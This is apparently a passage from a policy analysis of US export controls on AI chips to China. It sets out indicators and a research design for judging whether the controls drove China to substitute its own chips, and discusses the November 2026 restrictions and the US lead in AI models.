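| Cost of renting an Nvidia chip in China | It stays far above the price abroad | It falls towards the price abroad |
| Huawei's total computing output | It shrinks relative to Nvidia's | It grows faster than Nvidia's |
| Use of Chinese chips where buyers have a choice | Buyers switch back when Nvidia's are available | Buyers stay with Chinese chips |

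None of these would show that controls caused the substitution. To test this, economists could compare the kinds of chipmaking equipment that the United States restricted in 2022 with similar kinds it left alone. If Chinese toolmakers gained market share much faster in the restricted kinds, the controls probably caused the difference. Crosignani and colleagues used a similar design to study American suppliers.

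Kessler said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications and their status. Publishing the number of chips delivered, without naming the buyers, would show how many of the 879,000 reached China.

The restrictions of November 2026 may also test how much Chinese developers depend on American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that Washington and American developers moved that month to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation together, and imagines the American lead growing to nine months from the current three to six. This guess will take time to check because Chinese models released this winter were mostly trained before the restrictions. A wider gap in the second half of 2027 would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on American technology. If the gap stayed at three months, supporters of controls would have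 to show that Chinese developers had got around the new restrictions.
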